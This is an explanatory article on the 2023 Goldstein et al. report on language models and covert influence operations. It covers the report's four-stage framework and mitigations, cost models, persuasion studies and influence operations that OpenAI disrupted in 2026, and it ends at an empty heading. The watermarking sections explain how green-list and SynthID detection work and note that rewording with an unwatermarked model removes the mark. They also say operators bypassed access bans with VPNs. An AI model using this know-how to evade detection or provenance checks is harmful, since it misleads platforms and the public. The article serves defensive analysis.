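# The 2023 Goldstein et al. framework for countering AI-enabled influence operations

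## The report and its four-stage framework

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. Governments, political parties, hired firms and sometimes single individuals run such operations. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) examined how language models, the AI systems that write text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, could change these operations, and what could weaken operations that use these models. To address the second question, they built a framework of four stages that an AI-written campaign has to pass through and fourteen measures that could interrupt it.

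Josh Goldstein, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova worked on the report at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Girish Sastry and Matthew Gentzel worked for OpenAI, and Renée DiResta worked for the Stanford Internet Observatory, which investigated the abuse of social media. They circulated a white paper and held a two-day workshop on it in October 2021 with 30 experts in AI, influence operations and policy. They then continued their research until they published the report in January 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six weeks earlier, but the report's list of leading models dates from September 2022.

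The authors say that their conclusions are their own and not a consensus of the workshop. They also disclose that several of them worked for an AI developer, which matters most where a countermeasure would make AI developers lose customers. They say that they do not represent many of the communities that AI-enabled operations may affect. They covered only text because researchers had already given deepfake images and video more attention, because AI text seemed particularly hard to distinguish from human writing, and because access to it was spreading fast. They called their work "inherently speculative" and described possibilities without making explicit forecasts or endorsing any countermeasure.

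On the day of the report's release, CyberScoop wrote in *Researchers* that there was no evidence that any influence operation had used a language model. Goldstein told the outlet that it was critical to avoid "threat inflation". Workshop participants writing for CSER, a Cambridge research centre on extreme risks, later called the report well balanced but thought it had underexplored how AI could help people judge what they read.

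### What counts as an influence operation

The definition depends on concealment, regardless of whether the message is true or who sends it. Someone who poses as a local and posts accurate news about a corrupt minister is part of an influence operation, but an embassy that posts its opinions under its own name is not. Staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St Petersburg, posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists. Operations can also be domestic. One campaign in support of Tanzania's government filed false copyright complaints against the Twitter accounts of Tanzanian activists. The report uses "propagandist" for whoever runs an operation, at home or abroad.

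The report analyzes operations using the ABC model from François's *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), which separates manipulative actors, deceptive behavior and harmful content. In one of François's examples, a group of Twitter accounts spread news on 11 September 2014 of toxic fumes from a chemical accident in Louisiana. The content was a hoax that included videos. The behavior was coordination that made a few accounts look like a spontaneous local panic. The actor was the Internet Research Agency, though the platforms and the US government took years to confirm this. The separation is useful because one element may be genuine while another is fake, as when real activists use automated accounts to make themselves look numerous.

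An influence operation can work through its content by persuading people of something, strengthening what they already believe, or distracting them from a story the propagandist wants them to ignore. Posts meant to distract don't have to be persuasive or even well made. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union spread the claim that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory. A 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans still believed this, but the figure doesn't show how many believed it because of the Soviet campaign. The effect is clearer in a 2016 case, when the Internet Research Agency used Facebook to organize both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, neither of which would have happened otherwise.

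Operations can also erode trust in information generally. Their content hardly matters for this purpose, and being discovered may even help them, because people who learn that a forum is full of fake posts begin to doubt the real ones too. Goldstein and colleagues cite survey experiments in which people who had learned about deepfakes became more likely to mistake real videos for fakes.

Both effects are hard to measure. Researchers mostly count clicks and shares, which are weak evidence of changed minds. One study of American Twitter users in late 2017 found that contact with Internet Research Agency accounts had no substantial effect on their political attitudes.

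Resources, content quality and detectability limited past influence campaigns. Writers and fake accounts cost money, and a small campaign rarely reaches its audience. People tend to dismiss messages that are badly argued or that clash with what they already think. Platforms and outside researchers also look for operations, and small slips give them away, such as a misused idiom or a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe. Fake journalists working for Russian military intelligence were exposed after an editor noticed that they had plagiarized one another. The report was written because a language model could plausibly ease all three limits.

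### Language models and access to them

Developers make a language model by training a neural network on a huge amount of text to predict the next word. In 2022, training a leading model from scratch cost tens of millions of dollars. It is much cheaper to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples so that it picks up a style or task. One researcher fine-tuned a freely downloadable model on posts from 4chan, a notoriously abusive message board, and then published more than 30,000 of the model's posts there.

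How much a developer can do about misuse depends on the access it gives to its model. It can keep the model private, as DeepMind did with Gopher. It can act as an AI provider, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, and let customers send requests and receive text through a programming interface (an API) without giving them the model itself. The provider can then monitor customers' use and cut them off. Or the developer can publish the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, after which anyone can download the model, fine-tune it and run it unobserved. The authors call such models "public"; the common term now is "open-weight". In 2022 the largest open-weight model, BLOOM, had 175 billion parameters, about a third as many as the largest private models.

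### The four stages

The framework borrows an idea that computer security specialists call a kill chain. A cyberattack involves a series of steps, as Schneier explained in *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain* (2019), and defenders can disrupt it at any of them.

Goldstein and colleagues base the four stages of their framework on what a propagandist needs. Somebody must have built a model that writes realistic text (model design and construction). The propagandist must be able to use such a model reliably, whether as a customer or by building or stealing one (model access). The text must then reach people through accounts, websites or comment forms (content dissemination), and there must be an audience that it can influence (belief formation).

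Suppose a trade association wants a state regulator to drop a proposed rule, and hires a marketing firm to make the public appear to oppose it. The firm plans to submit 20,000 comments, each worded differently and signed with the name of a resident who didn't write it.

The firm does nothing at the construction stage because it relies on a model that a developer trained months or years before. Any obstacle must already be in place, such as a detectable trace in the model's output or a limit on the chips or data used to train it. At the access stage, the firm opens an account with an AI provider, and as a marketing company it looks like an ordinary customer. The provider could still cap how much text the firm generates, or notice thousands of letters to one agency and close the account. But if the firm then downloads an open-weight model, the provider can't control how the firm uses it.

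In the dissemination stage, the operators submit the comments through the regulator's web form. The agency could check identities or ask AI providers whether their models had produced the text. In the belief formation stage, the audience is a few officials, who may conclude that voters hate the rule. Officials are harder to fool if they know how little such comments now cost to produce, but those who grow suspicious of every comment will also stop listening to real residents.

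In 2017 companies sent the US Federal Communications Commission millions of comments on net neutrality, using real customers' names. The comments followed a template with swapped synonyms, which made them fairly easy to recognize as coordinated. In 2019 a Harvard medical student used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write comments on Idaho's Medicaid program and submitted them. Volunteers could not tell these comments from human ones.

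In a more recent but less clear case, Southern California's air-quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments against rules to phase out gas appliances. The comments came from CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5 in June 2025. Canary Media reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules* that environmental and health advocates wanted officials to investigate whether the opposition was largely fake.

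The imagined campaign also shows a limit of the chain. A firm that loses its model can go back to paying people to write. Obstacles at the first two stages therefore make a campaign more expensive or clumsier but do not necessarily end it. Identity checks and sceptical readers also work against human-written comments. The authors acknowledge that influence operations do not need AI to succeed, and they meant their list to complement broader efforts.

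That list has fourteen entries, which they call mitigations.

| Stage | Mitigation | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Model design and construction | Build models whose output software can detect | AI developers |
| Model design and construction | Build models that stick more closely to facts | AI developers |
| Model design and construction | Spread "radioactive data" online: altered text that leaves detectable traces in models trained on it | AI researchers, media companies or governments |
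| Model design and construction | Restrict the collection of training data | Governments |
| Model design and construction | Control access to AI hardware | Governments |
| Model access | Impose stricter usage restrictions on models | AI providers |
| Model access | Develop new norms for releasing models | AI providers |
| Model access | Close security vulnerabilities that allow theft or tampering | AI providers |
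| Content dissemination | Coordinate to identify AI content | Platforms and AI providers |
| Content dissemination | Require "proof of personhood", a check that a human being is behind the account | Platforms |
| Content dissemination | Reduce exposure to misleading AI content | Agencies, firms and media that rely on public input |
| Content dissemination | Adopt provenance standards: signed records of where a file came from and how people edited it | Software and hardware makers, publishers, platforms |
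| Belief formation | Run media literacy campaigns | Schools, governments and other institutions |
| Belief formation | Offer AI tools that help readers judge content | Developers |

### Four criteria, and what the framework leaves out

The authors assess every mitigation on four criteria. Technical feasibility is whether anyone can implement it with technology that exists or is within reach. Social feasibility is whether politics, law and institutions allow it. To judge this, the authors suggest asking whether one actor could go ahead alone, whether that actor has a reason to, and whether existing law permits it. Downside risk is the harm the measure itself could do, for instance by encouraging censorship or favoring some languages over others. Impact is how much it would reduce the threat.

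A mitigation's feasibility and its impact can conflict sharply, as two extreme examples in the report show. Finding and removing all AI-written text on the internet would eliminate the threat, but nobody has the technical means to do it and society would not accept it. Warning people about AI-written content is easier but would achieve much less.

Goldstein and colleagues briefly assess each mitigation against each criterion, but they do not combine the assessments into a score. They leave the weighing to whoever would have to act. They also leave open whether companies should act voluntarily or be compelled by law, and stress that naming a company to carry out a measure does not imply that the measure should be voluntary. This restraint suits a subject with so little evidence, but it gives little help to a legislator who has time for only one bill and must choose which measure to pursue.

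The authors deliberately left two kinds of response out of the four stages. One is changing what propagandists want to do, through international norms or threats of retaliation. The other is repairing the damage after a successful campaign has changed people's beliefs. Elsewhere in the report, the authors imagine a coalition of states that agrees not to use language models for propaganda and punishes members that break the agreement, but they list this as an unknown rather than a mitigation. They write that both kinds of response deserve more attention.

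Earlier kill chains covered more of the propagandist's work. CSET's *AI and the Future of Disinformation Campaigns*, a 2021 series that Sedova also worked on, covered operations from reconnaissance of the audience to the point where targets change their minds or protest. Schneier derived eight steps from the Soviet HIV campaign, starting with finding divisions in a society, and considered deterrence important at every step. He also warned that the steps of an influence operation overlap and can come in any order, so breaking a single link may stop a cyberattack but will not stop propaganda.

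## What the report expected, and what operations have since done with AI

Goldstein and colleagues used the ABC model to work out what language models might change about influence operations. They listed seven possible changes.

| Element | Expected change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, of more kinds | Propaganda becomes cheaper to write |
| Actors | Firms that run operations for hire become more important | Firms that automate their writing gain an advantage |
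| Behavior | Campaigns grow larger | Output no longer depends on the number of writers |
| Behavior | Existing tactics become more efficient | Operators can, for example, cheaply test messages on one platform before spreading them on others |
| Behavior | New tactics appear | A chatbot can argue with one person in real time |
| Content | Messages become more credible and persuasive | Models make up for operators' poor knowledge of a language or culture |
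| Content | Propaganda becomes harder to discover | Models can word every post differently, so investigators can't search for repeated text |

Goldstein et al. were highly confident in the broader judgment that language models would be useful to influence operations. They made no explicit forecasts, so a change they described that hasn't happened is not a failed prediction.

The report had some early evidence to draw on. In one field experiment, researchers sent more than 30,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, half written by students and half by GPT-3. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails slightly less often on some topics, and there was no detectable difference on others.

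### What a post costs

Several of the expected changes depend on AI making propaganda cheaper, and the authors give a simple calculation of when it does. It uses six quantities:

- n is the number of usable posts the propagandist wants.
- w is the hourly wage.
- L_h is the number of posts a person can write in an hour.
- L_r is the number of AI-written posts a person can review in an hour.
- c is the cost of generating one post with the model.
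- p is the share of the model's posts that are good enough to use.

A human writer costs w/L_h per post, so a campaign written by people costs nw/L_h.

A propagandist using a model has to generate n/p posts to get n usable ones, or two for every one kept if half are usable. Each generated post costs c to produce and w/L_r to review, whether or not the reviewer accepts it. The campaign therefore costs (n/p)(c + w/L_r).

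For someone using an existing model, c is usually tiny compared with wages. Ignoring c, the model is cheaper whenever L_r/L_h > 1/p, which means that reviewing must be faster than writing by a factor larger than the number of posts the model generates, on average, for each good one.

In a hypothetical campaign of 1,000 posts, workers earn $12 an hour and can write 10 posts or review 100 in that time, while generating a post with the model costs $0.002. Having people write all the posts would cost $1,200. If half of the model's posts are usable, workers must review 2,000 at a total cost of 12.2 cents each, and the campaign costs $244. If only a tenth are usable, they must review 10,000, and the campaign costs $1,220, slightly more than human writing. Only $20 of that pays for the model. If every post were usable, the campaign would still cost $122, nearly all of it for reviewers, so the propagandist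 could save much more only by posting text without review.

Musser's *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) applied an equivalent equation to estimates for Russian operations. Job advertisements and press reports suggested wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an average of 44 cents per human-written post. Nobody had measured how much faster reviewing a post is than writing one, so Musser drew 10,000 random values, assuming it was 2 to 10 times faster. On average, a model began to save money once about 25% of its posts were usable. At 75%, it saved more than $3 million on a campaign of 10 million tweets and cut the cost of each post by about two-thirds. Musser estimated from Twitter's disclosures that some real campaigns had been larger, with about 17 million tweets from accounts linked to Serbia and about as many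 from accounts linked to Saudi Arabia.

Musser also calculated how much a propagandist loses when an AI provider detects the campaign and closes its accounts, assuming that each closure takes up half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. On that assumption, detection has little effect if the provider catches fewer than one post in a thousand, but it removes any reason to use the model if the provider catches one in ten. A propagandist who can switch to an open-weight model loses much less. If that model performs 90% as well, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million tweets.

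The calculation covers only writing, and Musser points out that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the text they post. Three million dollars is also a small sum for a government. The savings matter more to small groups and to firms competing on price, and the authors expected new propagandists to come from among them.

### Persuasion and volume

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein and other researchers tested how well propaganda written by GPT-3 persuades readers. They took articles from real covert campaigns, had GPT-3 write articles making the same claims, and surveyed about 8,200 Americans on whether they agreed with those claims. About 24% of those who hadn't read an article agreed, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. GPT-3's articles could match the originals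 when a person improved the instructions or discarded weak articles. The experiment used a model from 2020, so its result is probably a minimum for what AI can do.

Later models can also argue with their readers. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered much less, although Goldstein and colleagues had thought it a promising use. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, but that would probably not deter a propagandist. The participants had agreed to a conversation, however, whereas a propagandist would first have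 to get strangers to start one.

The evidence from real operations is stronger on volume than on persuasion. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, before and after it began using a language model to rewrite articles. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones. A before-and-after comparison of one site can't rule out other causes, such as new staff or more money. But the results fit the report's expectation that campaigns would grow, and suggest that DC Weekly grew without becoming less persuasive.

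Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) studied several campaigns and came to a similar view in *Cheap Tricks*, a report for Graphika, a company that investigates influence operations. They call the material "AI slop" in the subtitle and write that AI has increased the speed and scale of propaganda, whereas researchers had expected it to make propaganda more sophisticated.

AI can also disguise repetition, as Goldstein and colleagues expected. For *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025), researchers had ChatGPT reword messages that two American disinformation campaigns had copied and pasted many times. Among 1,200 participants, the reworded messages created a stronger impression than the copies that many people believed the story, but they were no more persuasive on most other measures. Software for detecting AI text failed to recognize the reworded messages.

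### Five operations from 2026

OpenAI publishes reports on influence operations it has caught using ChatGPT, and rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo designed to measure how far an operation has spread. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform and within its own circle. In Category 4, mainstream media carry the operation's message, and in Category 5, prominent people repeat it. A Category 6 operation leads to a policy response or violence. When OpenAI reported on its first five operations in May 2024, it rated none above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

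OpenAI described five more in June, August and October 2026.

| Operation | Likely origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | China | Comments and images blaming AI data centers for high electricity prices | No separate rating; no meaningful spread |
| Tech and Tariffs | China | Short comments and cartoons against US trade and technology policy | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Low end of 3 |
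| Bogus Bylines | Iran | Polishing and pitching articles by fake journalists | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Russia | Internal reports to superiors | 5 |

The two Chinese operations come closest to the popular picture of AI propaganda. Operators had AI write comments in bulk and posted them from fake accounts, but hardly anyone reacted. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) attributes Data Center Bandwagon to a team that probably worked at a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. OpenAI also thought the Iranian operation looked like the work of a hired firm. Both cases are consistent with the report's expectation that firms for hire would grow, but that industry was already expanding before ChatGPT, so they don't show that AI caused the growth.

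Goldstein and colleagues thought that language models would spare propagandists from plagiarizing, a risky shortcut that had exposed the fake journalists of Russian military intelligence. The operators of the International Burke Institute used ChatGPT and still plagiarized. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the institute's website, which claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The operators had told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian, but another article called Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

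### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

Dark Clark, the most successful of the five, ran a supposed research institute called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its stated head, Mia Clark, was an invented person. The people who ran it worked from Russia and mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) named no agency behind them but noted links to Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group's influence business.

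The institute employed people in Latin America who interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing who paid them. Most of what it published was their original work, as Antoniuk reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

The Russians also produced fakes, and they did use AI for these. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes fake recordings of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia, the group released a recording in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, a claim the government had to deny.

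The operatives said they had posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event. A Polish outlet then reported the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. This political response made the operation the widest-reaching that OpenAI had come across, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

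ChatGPT played a modest part. The operatives used it mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of their work. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operatives were using AI to do less work and that this helped to get them caught.

The case does not fit Goldstein and colleagues' expectation that language models would remove the need to "hire real people". In 2020, people linked to the Internet Research Agency hired freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for, and the scheme collapsed when some of the journalists looked into their employer. Six years later, Dark Clark still hired people, although it had a far better model than any Goldstein and colleagues knew. A plausible reason is that local staff could interview experts as well as write, and they gave the institute real employees.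 The cost model includes the number of posts but not credibility.

Bogus Bylines fits the report's expectations better. Its operators posed as seven invented journalists and offered editors long articles about the war between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. Most outlets were small or medium-sized, though one had almost two million Facebook followers. One of the fake journalists appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone can post, so at least one placement did not need an editor's approval. The operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes or replies.

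Linvill thought AI had done more than save this operation effort, because the articles read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to print them. He said a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to get such articles published a few years earlier. Goldstein and colleagues had expected models to make up for operators' weak command of a language, and this is the clearest recent case.

### What OpenAI's reports leave out

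OpenAI can report only on people who used its own models and whom it caught. A propagandist who runs an open-weight model on a private computer won't appear in its reports, and OpenAI notes that Chinese plans for covert online operations emphasize such models. Others use competing services. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, writes that Iranian state propagandists used Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used it to mass-produce articles. OpenAI may also see only part of an operation it has caught. Dark Clark's operators, for example, could have used ChatGPT for reports and another model for propaganda.

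The ratings have weaknesses too. Some of the evidence comes from operators' reports to their bosses, and Dark Clark's operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) revisited a Russian operation that had earlier received a 3, partly because it claimed media partnerships that were probably fictional. A high rating also shows only that a message spread, and nobody has measured whether Dark Clark changed any Latin American's opinion of Ukraine.

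Interviews can reach people whom no AI provider has caught. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp and colleagues (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, as well as Indian influencers and consultants who make political content. The Indian creators wanted to persuade rather than deceive, and they often made their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble. Much of their work would therefore not count as an influence operation under Goldstein and colleagues' definition. In both countries, AI was useful mainly for producing material faster in several languages and formats, and for helping that material evade detection.

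### Was writing ever the bottleneck?

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that the internet already held far more false content than anyone read, and that demand limited its influence, because a small group of people seek out most of it and producing more would not make others want it. They thought better writing would add little, since misinformation producers could already make their work look credible. They also doubted that personalized messages would do much, because there was little evidence that political targeting changes minds.

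Their argument explains the Chinese operations well, which used ChatGPT to produce plenty of comments but drew little attention. The argument also fits Dark Clark, which reached the public through schools, news outlets and a politician.

This argument is weaker where someone has to read whatever arrives. Editors reading pitches and officials reading public comments may judge a message by how well it is written or how many others agree with it, so good prose or sheer volume can itself get propaganda taken seriously. Bogus Bylines got past editors this way, while its social media comments, written with the same model, went almost unnoticed. The report's expectations about cost and quality therefore hold best for operations aimed at gatekeepers such as editors and officials. Simon and colleagues have so far been more accurate about the mass posting that most people associate with bots.

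### The critical unknowns

Goldstein and colleagues also named five "critical unknowns" that would determine how far propagandists adopt language models.

One question in the report was when easy-to-use tools for generating text would become available to the public. ChatGPT was already an early example when the report came out, though the report's summary of the technology in 2022 still listed no free online tool that could produce the best available text at scale. None of the operators in the 2026 cases needed to know anything about machine learning.

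Another question was which skills useful for influence operations would emerge from ordinary AI research. One is sustained, persuasive conversation. Goldstein et al. described the models of 2022 as capable of little interactivity, and the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues show how much that has changed.

The evidence only partly settles whether propagandists would do better with specialized models. All five operations of 2026 used a general commercial product, and Musser calculated that even states running many large campaigns a year would probably not save money by training their own models. But Hackenburg and colleagues made models much more persuasive through additional training, which costs far less than building a model.

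Goldstein et al. also wondered whether propagandists would invest heavily in AI. At least one company, the Chinese technology firm GoLaxy, seems to have done so. Leaked documents indicate that it has been using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). The number of others that have made similar investments is unknown.

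The report's last unknown was whether governments or industries would develop norms against using language models for propaganda. AI providers now ban accounts that do so. States show little sign of restraint, and the operators in Russia, China and Iran used VPNs to get around OpenAI's ban on access from their countries.

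## Limiting how models are built and who can use them

Eight of the framework's fourteen mitigations limit how models are built or who can use them. Five apply while developers are building the model. Goldstein and colleagues generally rated these five low on social feasibility, because most affect only individual models and getting every capable developer to agree would be very hard. They wrote that the most reliable measure would be not to build large language models at all, but that this was extremely unlikely. The other three apply at the framework's second stage, model access. The Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators who reached ChatGPT through VPNs got past a barrier at this stage.

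### Watermarking text

In 2022, software could recognize text from older models such as GPT-2 by its statistical quirks, but it did worse with larger models. Developers can make detection easier by deliberately adding a pattern to a model's text. Goldstein and colleagues doubted that this would ever let anyone attribute a single social media post to a model. A short text has little room for a hidden pattern, and propagandists may be able to spot and remove a pattern that is clear enough to detect. The authors left open whether it could work for larger bodies of text.

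Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, published a method in the same month. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The watermark adjusts these probabilities each time:

1. Software converts the previous token into a number and feeds it to a random number generator.
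2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. The software raises the scores of the green tokens a little before the model picks one.

After "Barack", the model will still write "Obama" even if "Obama" is red, because hardly anything else could follow. Where several words would do equally well, it will tend to pick a green one. The lists change with every token, so readers don't notice a pattern. But anyone who knows the rule can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. The test is

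z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where

- T is the number of tokens in the text.
- G is the number of green tokens.
- γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list.

Someone who doesn't know the lists will use about γT green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, or how far the count typically differs from γT. A z of 4 therefore means that the count is four standard deviations above γT. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used 4 as their threshold, which unmarked text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000.

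Suppose that half the vocabulary is green and that a watermarked model picks green tokens 70% of the time. A 200-token text will have 140 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance, which gives a z-score of 5.7, well above the threshold of 4. A 30-token post will have 21, compared with 15 expected by chance, and a z-score of only 2.2. To catch even half of such posts, a platform would have to lower its threshold to about 2.2, which would increase the number of human posts wrongly flagged from about 30 per million to about 14,000 per million.

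At this strength, a text needs 100 tokens to reach the threshold, so the report's doubt about single posts was largely justified. Watermarks are much easier to detect in larger bodies of text, so investigators who already suspect an account can test all its posts together. Fifty posts of 30 tokens have a combined z of about 15. A stronger watermark also reduces the amount of text needed. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments, about 80% of tokens were green and the test detected 98.4% of 200-token passages. With 80% green tokens, a 45-token text would reach the threshold, but pushing a model harder toward green tokens can make its writing worse.

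The test is weakest on predictable text, such as a famous quotation, where the model has little choice of words. The false positive rate is also less certain than the formula suggests. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026) examined 4,000 unwatermarked texts written by language models and found their scores did not quite follow the normal curve the formula assumes. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-test can produce more false positives than expected. This matters to a platform that checks millions of posts and punishes the accounts it flags.

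Rewriting is a bigger problem. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that removing the watermark from a long text would require changing roughly a quarter of its tokens. That would be tedious by hand, but a propagandist can have an unwatermarked model reword the whole text in seconds.

Google believes it was the first company to use a text watermark on a large scale, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, SynthID-Text, which marks the output of Google's Gemini chatbot. It chooses each token through a small tournament. In a simple version, the model proposes eight candidates according to its usual probabilities, and software pairs them off. A secret key and the four preceding tokens determine a random score for each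 candidate, and the higher score in each pair wins. After three rounds with different scores, the winner becomes the next token. Watermarked text therefore has unusually high scores, which anyone with the key can measure.

SynthID can preserve the model's usual probabilities on average, so it can watermark text without making the writing worse. Google compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not, and found no loss of quality. But Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that no method of detecting AI text is foolproof, and that larger models' next words tend to be more predictable, which leaves fewer word choices for embedding a watermark.

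SynthID-Text also identifies only text from models that use it. Google has made the software freely available, but anyone who runs an open-weight model controls how it picks its words and can leave the watermark out. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) tested a possible solution, training models to produce the watermark by themselves. This worked, but the models lost the ability when the researchers fine-tuned them on ordinary text. The same technique could let someone put an imitation of another company's watermark on harmful text to damage that company's reputation.

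Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The European Commission proposed extra time for systems already on the market in its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026. The requirement may lead more companies to watermark text, which would help identify careless operators who use commercial chatbots, but it will do little about operators who run their own models.

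### Radioactive data

Researchers at Meta had shown that "radioactive" images, altered too slightly for people to notice, left a trace in a model trained on them, even when they made up only 1% of the training images. Goldstein and colleagues considered whether researchers, media companies or governments could post radioactive text online, where developers would unknowingly collect it for future models. Unlike most measures at this stage, this would not require developers to cooperate. But it would mean secretly filling the internet with altered text, it would work only in the languages of that text, and developers might filter it out. They also thought it "deeply unclear" whether it would make AI text any easier to detect.

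Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in models trained on it. They had one model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a green-list watermark, and fine-tuned a second model on various mixtures of watermarked and ordinary pairs. They then fed watermarked text to the second model and checked whether its next-token predictions leaned toward green tokens. Even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked, a trace as strong as the one they found would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

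However, this test required access to the second model's parameters. The trace was hardly detectable in the model's ordinary output. The method can therefore show that a developer trained on another company's text, but platforms can't use it to identify which posts a model wrote. A share of 5% would also be hard to reach in training data from the whole web. If the effect holds for SynthID-Text as well, Google is already spreading radioactive data unintentionally, since people publish Gemini's answers online.

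### Models that stick to facts

Language models learn to imitate human writing, including common falsehoods. Goldstein and colleagues saw promising progress in training models to consult the web or rewarding them for accurate answers, but they doubted that this would stop influence operations, most of which build on something true. For example, an operation could post nothing but accurate reports of crimes by members of one ethnic group, and every post would pass a fact-check. Goldstein and colleagues also thought that a more truthful model might make propagandists more persuasive, although Hackenburg and colleagues later found that training models to persuade made them less accurate.

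Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, tried to train models not to use the rhetoric of propaganda. They asked Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to write propaganda in support of various claims, and a classifier judged 77% of the articles to be propaganda. They then fine-tuned the model on pairs of articles about the same claim, training it to prefer the non-propagandistic article in each pair. With the best of three training methods, the share fell to 10%. The average number of rhetorical techniques, such as name-calling and appeals to fear, fell from 24.1 to 1.8 per article. Instructing OpenAI's GPT-4o to be factual and not to write propaganda did not work, as the classifier still judged 99% of its articles to be propaganda.

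These results concern style, and the researchers did not measure whether the articles persuaded anyone. A model with this training could still write a calm article supporting a misleading claim, which is probably what the operators of Bogus Bylines needed to get past editors. Since Llama 3.1 is open-weight, a propagandist can use the original version instead.

### Training data and chips

Governments could make language models harder to build by restricting the data or hardware that developers need. Developers train models on text copied from millions of websites, and privacy laws could limit this copying. Goldstein and colleagues suggested that developers would then rely more on news and encyclopedias, which might make models more truthful and worse at imitating how particular groups talk. But they thought strict limits would require great political will and hurt other industries. Badly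 designed limits could hinder researchers who investigate influence campaigns more than the people who run the campaigns. The limits would also have little effect unless they covered developers everywhere.

Chips are easier to control because the supply chain depends on a few companies. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Goldstein and colleagues expected this to slow the development of Chinese language models but called export controls a blunt instrument. They also noted that governments, often the most effective propagandists, can get around such controls. The United States has since partly relaxed the restrictions. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed, to approved Chinese customers. Meanwhile, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and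 Moonshot have built highly capable models, and chip controls cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

### Restricting access

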